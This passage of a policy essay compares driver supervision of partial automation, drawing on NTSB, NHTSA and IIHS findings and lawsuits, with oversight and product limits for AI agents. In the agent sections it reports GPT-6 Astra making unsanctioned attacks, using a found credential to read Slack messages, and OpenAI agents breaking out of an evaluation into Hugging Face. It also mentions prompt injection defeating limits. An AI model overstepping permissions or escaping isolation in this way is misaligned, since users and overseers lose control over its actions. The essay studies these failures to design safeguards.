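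Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 percent of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user should approve 97 percent of them. The increase doesn't show that users have become less careful either, since the model may have started proposing better commands. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans invite more disagreement than individual commands do, but this figure is more telling because it shows that users who approve almost every command will read and turn down a proposal.

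A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. In those sessions, users catch no bad commands before they run unless they happen to be watching the screen.

Judging a command is a narrower task than relying on a model's advice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped knowledge workers with some tasks, but their performance dropped on tasks beyond the model's abilities. The workers evidently did not correct all the model's mistakes. But we cannot tell from the lower performance whether they failed to notice the errors or noticed them and trusted the model anyway, and companies would need to respond differently to each.

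### A company that doubled its output

He et al. studied a software company with several hundred engineers, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

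By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and attributed only part of this increase, a gain of about 1.5 times, to AI tools.

The number of people reviewing the code rose by half while the number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and very little of it went to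 the extra work.

Yet quality did not visibly suffer. Merge rates barely changed, and the company did not undo changes more often. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature.

This has several possible explanations. Automated reviewers, which covered about 84 percent of pull requests by the end, may have caught the errors that humans no longer did. The human reviews that stopped may not have been catching much. Or the missed errors may still be in the code, since a company can undo only the mistakes it notices. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is especially weak evidence, because it will stay high if reviewers approve everything.

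The study is therefore good evidence that human review became less thorough, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm followed. It covers only one company, which gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so the shift may be smaller at other companies.

He and colleagues also compared changes by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones were about as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers gave them more scrutiny than other changes, which counts against the idea that people simply trust AI-written code too much. The problem was the large number of AI-written changes.

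Other studies of code review fit this explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit many changes. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, although it was about 40 percent when the study followed the same active repositories throughout.

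*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had submitted to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61 percent. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, just as a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to record. The true share of unread changes may therefore be lower, and the figure cannot be treated as a failure rate.

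### Where review works

Human reviewers are more likely to catch failures when they have time. Bainbridge thought that an operator could safely shut a plant down by hand if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. A draft contract can wait much longer. The same model may therefore be much harder to supervise when it sends emails itself than when it only drafts them.

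Extra time does little for supervisors who have nothing independent to check against. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a legal database, and a recruiter can read the CV that the model has scored. Someone who has only the model's summary can judge only whether it sounds plausible, and fabrications usually do. Checking also has to take less effort than doing the work. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

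Volume is the condition that organisations can most easily control, and some software projects already limit what they review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, the no-review rate for agents' changes was 69 percent for tests, 41 percent for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 percent for bug fixes. Projects seem to review riskier changes more often, which is reasonable when nobody can read everything, but it depends on guessing correctly which changes are risky. Anthropic, which wants users to approve fewer actions by hand, still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

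Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person who merely approves a computer's decisions can provide "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a human in the loop can control a system effectively if the designers intended this from the start and can give a substantive argument that it works. For a coding agent or an office assistant, part of that argument could come from planting a few known errors and counting how many reviewers find, as Anthropic did. The planted errors would have to be rare. Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

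Checking does not help when a failure unfolds faster than a person can react. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

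## Limits built into the product

Engineers who design dangerous machines prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the people near it, and they rely on warnings only for the danger that remains. With a factory press that could crush a worker's hand, the designer might change the process so that nobody has to reach into the press. If that isn't possible, the designer can add a gate that stops the press when somebody opens it. A sign telling workers to keep their hands clear is the last resort, because it works only if every worker reads, remembers and obeys it on every shift.

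If a car cannot reliably detect crossing trucks, its maker can remove the hazard only by fixing the detection or leaving out automatic steering. The maker could instead add a guard that blocks automatic steering on roads where trucks cross, or one that checks whether the driver is watching. It could also put a warning in the owner's manual. Supervision by the driver is more like a warning than a guard, because both depend on a person doing the right thing at the right moment.

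A safeguard is most useful if it keeps working when the main system fails. When Uber tested self-driving software in Tempe, Arizona, it switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them. After a fatal crash, the NTSB found that this had removed a layer of protection (NTSB, 2021). Uber then worked with Volvo to keep the factory system running independently of Uber's software.

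### Keeping the system on suitable roads

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 cars to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. To enforce such a limit, the car usually locates itself by satellite, looks up the road on a map, and allows automatic steering to turn on only if the road is an approved type. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), its report on the Mountain View crash, notes that Level 2 cars could already identify the type of road they were on.

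Tesla added no such limit to Autopilot, which engaged on essentially any road where it could detect lane markings. The company told the NTSB that design-domain limits did not apply to a Level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also said Autopilot was safe on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. This is the argument from supervision again, but here the driver must also judge whether the road is suitable. At Delray Beach, where a Tesla hit a crossing truck in 2019, more than 34 side roads and driveways met the highway within five miles.

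Limiting the systems to certain types of road would have prevented only some of the crashes. Of the four Tesla crashes the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019, two happened on roads with cross traffic, where a limit would have kept Autopilot off. The Culver City and Mountain View crashes happened on freeways, which Tesla designed Autopilot for. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 also happened on freeways.

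Maps also miss conditions that change. The Ford's map in the Philadelphia crash showed a 55 mph limit where a work zone had lowered it to 45, although the NTSB thought the car's camera should have been able to read the signs. Maps don't show glare or fog, so a car can only avoid them if its software detects that the cameras can no longer see properly, which Tesla has struggled to achieve.

A limit can also reduce what the system does without switching it off. Tesla's release notes for FSD version 15, which Teslarati reproduces, describe a new mode for cars carrying a bike rack, in which the car does not reverse and pulls over near the destination. Tesla evidently accepts that some conditions call for a software limit even when a driver is supervising, which weakens its claim that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems.

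### What the NTSB asked for and what happened

In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) asked the NTSB to close the 2017 recommendation on verifying that makers had built in these limits, calling the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical, and unlikely to result in changes in available technologies". Operating conditions vary in many ways, including speed, weather, lighting and traffic. Systems differ widely between makers and change with software updates, while the law requires federal standards to be objective and practicable. NHTSA also pointed out that a system restricted to mapped roads would be hard to test safely on a closed track, and stressed that Level 2 drivers must stay fully engaged anyway.

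These are good reasons against a single test of every system and condition. They are weaker against a narrow rule, such as requiring automated steering to switch off on roads with cross traffic, because an inspector could check compliance by driving on a few such roads. NHTSA's prediction that nothing would change also looks odd, given that Tesla's software still lacked the limit the NTSB wanted.

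In the same letter, NHTSA said it had not found that Autopilot warranted a defect investigation. It opened one 14 months later. In 2021, the NTSB criticized reliance on defect powers because it means waiting for problems to occur. Those powers eventually led to a recall in December 2023, more than six years after the NTSB's request. The Delray Beach and Warrenton crashes both happened between the request and the recall.

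The NTSB publishes a status for each of its recommendations. "Acceptable" means the agency is satisfied with the response so far, even if the work is unfinished.

| NTSB recommendation | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit use to the conditions the system was built for (2017) | Six carmakers | By 2021, acceptable from Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, unacceptable from Tesla |
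| Sense the driver's engagement more effectively (2017) | The same six | The same split in 2021, and still five to one in March 2026 |
| Verify that makers limit use (2017) | NHTSA | NHTSA asked to close it in 2020; it remains on the agency's list of open recommendations |
| Evaluate Autopilot for safety defects (2020) | NHTSA | NHTSA asked to close it in 2020, then investigated from 2021; open, response acceptable |
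| Write performance standards for driver monitoring (2020) | NHTSA and SAE International | No US standard by March 2026, when the NTSB replaced it with a more specific request |
| Require monitoring that meets those standards (2020) | NHTSA | Replaced at the same time |

SAE International never responded to its part of the request. NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that it had enough expertise to write the standards without SAE's help, according to the NTSB's report on the BlueCruise crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

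### Checking that the driver is watching

The cheapest way to check for a driver is to measure torque, the turning force a hand exerts on the steering wheel. Tesla used this method in the cars the NTSB investigated. The weight of a resting hand often registers, but a light touch may not, and a hand on the wheel is a poor sign of where the driver is looking. In the last minute before the Mountain View crash, the car detected no torque 43 percent of the time and issued no warning. At that time, the software let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes in some highway conditions.

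Tesla later shortened the intervals. By early 2020, a car going 25 mph gave its first visual alert after 60 seconds without torque, and a car going 90 mph did so after 10 seconds, or a quarter of a mile. NHTSA had found that most crashes leave the driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react, so alerts this slow can't be relied on to prevent a particular crash. At best, they make drivers look up more often over a long trip, and the IIHS's Autopilot study suggests that many drivers learn to silence them instead.

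Cabin cameras are better because they can detect where the driver is looking. General Motors fitted an infrared camera to the steering column of its Cadillac CT6 in 2018. But Ford's BlueCruise also has an eye-tracking camera, and neither driver in the fatal BlueCruise crashes triggered an alert in the last seconds before the crash.

In San Antonio, the driver looked back and forth between the car's central screen and the road. In the final five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the alert timer, which triggered an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away. He had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

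In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had a test driver hold a phone there and look at it, the camera system recorded him as looking at the road.

Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver whose eyes have been off the road for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. That rule would probably have triggered a warning for the San Antonio driver. But he had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and had gone back to the screen, so a third might not have stopped him, since an alert still relies on the driver to correct himself.

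Ford responded that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures", according to Skores (2026) in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That may well be true, but it only addresses whether a part malfunctioned, and the camera had worked as Ford designed it. CBT News reports that the NTSB concluded the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

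In April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require systems that count accumulated glances and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. It also asked for limits on the car itself. It wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding, and it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. A speed cap works whether or not the driver is paying attention. The Ford in Philadelphia was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At that speed, a car has more than two and a half times the energy it has at 45 mph, and its braking system has much less time to respond.

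The strictest response to an inattentive driver is a lock-out, like the one Tesla added to Autopilot in 2016, which keeps the system off for the rest of the trip. It takes effect only after the driver has failed several times. Some cars also slow down and stop if the driver doesn't respond, which is safer than driving on unsupervised but dangerous if the car stops in a traffic lane. In October 2025, two Teslas using driver assistance stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and both drivers died when other vehicles hit them from behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla blacked out the crash narratives in its filings as confidential, so the public doesn't know why the cars stopped.

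Tesla, by contrast, has loosened its driver attention checks in version 15's faster driving profiles, and lists the change as an improvement. Drivers have less time to react in those profiles. Tesla may have found that the old setting produced too many needless alerts on open highways. It has not said how much looser the checks are, or published evidence that drivers in the faster profiles need less monitoring.

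### How the makers compare

For its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA questioned other carmakers and tested their cars on the road. It compared the driving conditions in which each system would operate, how each responded to hazards, how it checked the driver's engagement and how easily drivers could switch it on. Strict limits on where a system can be used might partly compensate for a weak attention check, since fewer hazards would arise when the driver was not looking. Likewise, close monitoring makes it less dangerous to allow a system on more roads. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it was lax on both.

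IIHS made its own comparison in March 2024. It rated 14 systems from nine makers, as IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes. For a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, warn by sight and sound, and slow the car to a stop if the driver does not respond. It must also not work above 80 mph, or with emergency braking or lane-departure protection off. None of the 14 earned a good rating. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. Some of the results:

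| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Safety features stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
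| Tesla FSD (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |

Ford's two systems scored best of all 14 for driver monitoring, and the rated cars included the model in both fatal BlueCruise crashes. Even the best camera system of its time missed what the NTSB found in those crashes. The ratings also suggest that the NTSB's "acceptable" responses did not always produce strong safeguards. IIHS tested systems from four of the five makers that had given those responses. It rated the BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo systems poor, one Nissan system marginal and the other Nissan system poor.

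The ratings are based on a system's design, so a poor rating does not show that a car crashes more. The requirements also do not cover road type, so a system could score well even if it operates on roads where trucks cross. Tesla's scores are for software from early 2023, before that year's recall.

IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer and calls it a convenience feature. It may still have a safety benefit, but that is hard to isolate because cars with partial automation usually also have emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. If automatic steering mainly offers convenience, though, makers have less reason to tolerate extra risk to keep it available everywhere.

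### European rules

European regulators have gone further than NHTSA in making attention checks compulsory. Since 2024 the EU has required new models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and since July 2026 it has required one in all new cars. UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for partial automation, and requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings. Countries apply the regulation through type approval, in which a national authority examines a system before the maker can sell it. The United States does not require this approval.

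In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD (Supervised) under Regulation 171. An EU-wide vote was due in October. Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request to protect commercial secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot see how the authority weighed FSD's known trouble with glare and stationary vehicles, or what limits it required.

Binding rules have changed what Tesla builds. An earlier UN rule on lane-keeping required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds with hands off the wheel, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met the rule. Its US cars, which were not subject to such a rule, could go 60 seconds at low speed before warning the driver.

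### Limits on AI agents

For an AI agent, removing the hazard would mean building a model that never mistakes data for instructions, which nobody knows how to do, or leaving out the tools that make its mistakes harmful. Most of the practical options are guards or warnings. An instruction that tells a model to stay off the internet is a warning, like a sign on a machine. Explicit instructions prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's early tests, but the model could still break the rule. A guard has to operate in the software around the model, where it works even if the model ignores its instructions or a prompt injection replaces them.

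Narrow permissions can limit an agent however it interprets a request. In the replayed task where Astra used a credential it had found to read Slack messages, an account with no access to that credential would have stopped it. But an agent with narrow permissions stops more often, and users who are tired of interruptions will be tempted to grant it everything, so the default matters. IIHS will not give a good rating to a system that runs with emergency braking off, and a developer could similarly keep a few restrictions that users cannot remove.

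Isolation from live systems also limits the agent directly. A coding agent can work on a copy of a program with invented customer records, so its mistakes damage only the copy until somebody moves the work to the live system. Isolation works much less well for an email assistant, because its messages have to reach real people. It can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, so a developer needs to test the barrier as thoroughly as the model behind it.

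Confirmation prompts rely on a person, and Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking only about irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, would reduce fatigue, but most dangerous commands would probably still get through. A better approach is to make more actions reversible. Software can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes or keep deleted files for a month, which gives people time to notice a mistake on their own. This moves the protection from the person to the product, but it cannot help when an agent leaks a password, because nobody can take the information back.

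Withholding an agent's tools in untested settings is the closest match to limiting driver assistance to certain types of road. A developer could let an agent browse shops but not buy anything until it had tested the agent on purchases. The developer often doesn't know the setting, though, while the company that builds a product on the model does. The developer could ship the riskier tools switched off and let that company switch them on after its own tests. The company would still make the decision, as Tesla left the choice of road to the driver, but it is more likely to think about a tool it has to turn on than one that is already working.

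### Stronger features for vetted users

Developers can also restrict who gets an ability. After classing GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability as critical, OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This limit is built into the product, but it is imperfect because the software has to tell from a request whether someone is attacking a system or defending it. The testers' version keeps its full abilities, so preventing misuse depends on the testers themselves, whom OpenAI has vetted.

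Vetting users is a reasonable defence against misuse but a poor one against the model overstepping. Even when an honest security tester has full access, the model could attack software outside the task, as Astra did in the UK institute's exercises, so vetted users need permissions and isolation at least as much as everyone else. A small hospital's security team may also lack the time or contacts to pass vetting, while a determined attacker can look for a less careful developer.

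Tesla uses a different kind of staged access, sending the first builds of version 15 to members of its Early Access Program a few weeks before the planned wide release. This limits how many people encounter a new fault, but early users are volunteers, mostly enthusiasts, and a few weeks may be too short to reveal a rare failure. Staged release suits AI models for the same reason and has the same weaknesses.

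### What can replace a design domain

Nobody can list every request that people will make of a general-purpose model, so a design domain based on topics won't work. But the developer can list the actions an agent can take, the accounts and data it can reach, how much it can spend, and which of its actions people can undo. A customer service agent might be able to read customers' orders and draft refunds of up to $50, but have no means of changing an address or sending money elsewhere. These limits hold whatever customers ask. Limiting driver assistance to certain types of road works similarly. The developer can't predict what other drivers will do, but can restrict the kinds of road on which the car has to deal with them.

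NHTSA's 2020 objections apply even more strongly to AI. Its uses vary more than roads do, the products differ more, and developers update them more often, so a single federal test for every agent would be impractical. An outside tester could still check the limits each developer claims. If a developer says its agent cannot spend more than $50 without approval, the tester can try to make it exceed that limit, including by prompt injection. A limit that holds only because the model usually follows its instructions would soon fail such a test, while one enforced by the payment system would hold even if the attack changed the model's behavior.

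Limits also make a product less useful, and a developer that adopts them alone may lose customers to a rival whose agent does more and asks less of its users. Carmakers faced the same pressure, and Tesla's permissive system stayed on sale beside more restricted ones for years. This is a reason for rules that bind every seller, as in Europe, at least for actions that can do serious harm.

Fabrication is much harder to contain in this way, because a model that invents a court case takes no action that software could block. A company can restrict a legal assistant to citing cases found in a database, which prevents invented citations but not false summaries of real cases. A general-purpose chatbot has no single database to check against, so its developer has to rely on training the model to admit ignorance and telling users to verify its answers.

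## Warnings, usage policies and legal responsibility

A warning can prevent harm if it reaches someone in time and tells them something they can act on. It can also protect the company that wrote it, because in court it is evidence that the user knew the risk and went ahead anyway. The same warning may protect the company well but do little to prevent harm. For example, a driver is unlikely to remember a line in the owner's manual about stopped vehicles when one appears, but the company's lawyer can still show that line to a jury years later.

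US law limits how far a warning can protect a maker from liability. A maker has a duty to warn of foreseeable dangers that are not obvious, and an adequate warning usually defeats a claim that it failed to do so. But an injured person can also claim that the design itself was defective. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US liability law that many courts follow, states that a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. This roughly matches engineers' preference for guards over warning signs.

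### Names and advertising

Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road, but for years it sold them a feature called Autopilot, a name that suggested they didn't have to. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it criticised the name for suggesting that the driver is not in control and said it may lead people to trust the system too much. Other makers mostly chose words such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

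A 2019 IIHS survey supports the agency's view. IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers only the names of several systems and asked what they thought they could safely do with each. Nearly half thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. Drivers don't always do what they say in surveys, but the comparison isolates the effect of the name.

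The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence Tesla used from May 2021 about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It said Tesla's cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot, according to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* (2026).

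California's DMV filed its accusations against Tesla in November 2023, and Tesla later renamed its "Full Self-Driving" system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot". *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided both suspensions.

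Tesla complied within about two months of the decision, which came more than four years after the advertising began. In Europe, regulators had leverage before sales started. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" there in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help secure approval. Tesla kept the old name in the US.

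US buyers have also sued over the "self-driving" claims. Tesla wants the federal appeals court for the western states to break up the classes of buyers, arguing that nobody has shown they all saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. That is a reasonable objection to paying every buyer, but a weaker argument about safety, because drivers see the product's name whether or not they visit the website.

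### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the person's expense. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

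The 2018 crash of Uber's test car in Tempe fits her description fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although the company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. They charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The human can still be at fault under this concept. The Tempe driver was not doing their job. A fair division of blame depends on what the person and the company could each have done with the time, information and control they had. Uber could have kept a second layer of braking, and it knew much more than the driver about how often its software failed.

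### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the main facts.

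Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and went to trial against Tesla. The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which repay losses, was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury also awarded them $200 million in punitive damages, against Tesla alone. The total of about $243 million was four times the $60 million the plaintiffs had offered to settle for, according to Fortune (2025).

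Tesla says that the driver, McGee, was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, while he looked for his phone. It argues that his recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The jury found that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make him inattentive.

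In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and was still filing arguments there in November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled.

The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla and want the court to cancel the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is Florida's legal limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The effect of a limit depends on which figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. But if that share is 33 percent, total compensatory damages were about $129 million,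 and three times that is more than the jury awarded.

The concept of a moral crumple zone only partly fits McGee. He took his eyes off the road at 62 mph, which most people would call reckless in any car. The jury agreed and gave him two thirds of the blame, but it still held Tesla responsible for the rest, despite the warnings. The road had an intersection that Autopilot had little ability to handle.

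One verdict is weak evidence of what courts will do. Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, and many similar cases were dismissed or settled. But the plaintiffs in both California cases had been in the car. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not agreed to anything, read any manual or had any chance to supervise the system. A warning to the driver does not reach the people the car might hit, so the argument from warnings is weakest when a bystander sues.

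### When the company becomes the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to keep blame away from people who are no longer driving. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

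The car may signal the user-in-charge to take over, but it must allow enough time to respond. The user loses immunity if they have not responded by the end of that period. The company also has duties before any crash, and it commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies safety information. An earlier act, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to wait for a dispute about software to be settled.

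The Act also creates offences for marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself. These offences are the only part of the Act that does much about partial automation. If the driver must watch the road, the car does not qualify as self-driving, and the driver keeps legal responsibility. A company can therefore avoid the Act's duties by continuing to require supervision, however poorly people supervise. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how the handover rules will work in practice.

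The principle could still apply to AI agents. Anthropic now leaves most of Claude Code's permission decisions to an automated check. If a developer has its own software approve an action, it is hard to justify blaming the user for the approval. The developer should be responsible for that action, and the user for the actions they still review, such as a final change to a live system.

### On-screen notices and forbidden uses

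ChatGPT and other chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true and doesn't inconvenience users, but it appears with every answer, correct or not, so it doesn't help them decide which answers to check. A driving alert at least sounds at particular moments. A chatbot's warning would be more useful if it flagged the less certain answers.

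Usage policies go further than warnings and forbid certain uses. They can be worthwhile because they let a developer close the account of someone who is planning a crime. They are a more doubtful defence in court, because a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it.

OpenAI relied on its terms in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that OpenAI had designed a defective product that gave a minor instructions for suicide, and had failed to warn them of known dangers. OpenAI replied in November that the causes included his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It said he had broken terms that prohibit asking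 for advice about self-harm, and it cited a clause against treating the output as the only source of truth.

OpenAI also pointed to rules that bar minors from using the service without a parent's consent and forbid users to get around its safeguards. DonanımHaber's *OpenAI, intihar davasında sorumluluğunu reddetti* reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT had directed the user to crisis lines and professional help more than 100 times. OpenAI added that he had told ChatGPT about having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and had said that people close to him ignored his requests for help. It also invoked the federal law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over content.

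Some of this bears on causation, and a jury may find it persuasive. The claim that the use was unforeseeable is much weaker. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a sharply critical commentary by the public defender Orlins, sets out these allegations, which have not yet been tested at trial. If they are true, the company was looking for this use and detected it while it was happening. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, says OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

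The rule on parental consent has a similar problem. A lawsuit filed in October 2026 alleges that children can open accounts without any check on consent, and that ChatGPT kept talking to a girl who had told it she was 12, although the terms set a minimum age of 13. El Cronista's *If you used ChatGPT before turning 18* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also argue the terms are void for minors, because California law bars minors from entering certain contracts. An unenforced age limit is like an operational design domain that does not restrict when drivers can use the system.

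No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI's defence works. The Raine case does not seem to have reached a verdict, and people are still filing similar claims. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three more. In April 2026 a federal judge let a family continue a case about a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. The ruling concerned whether that case could run beside a related one in state court, not whether ChatGPT was defective. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) adds that the state court had consolidated the related case with a dozen others against OpenAI.

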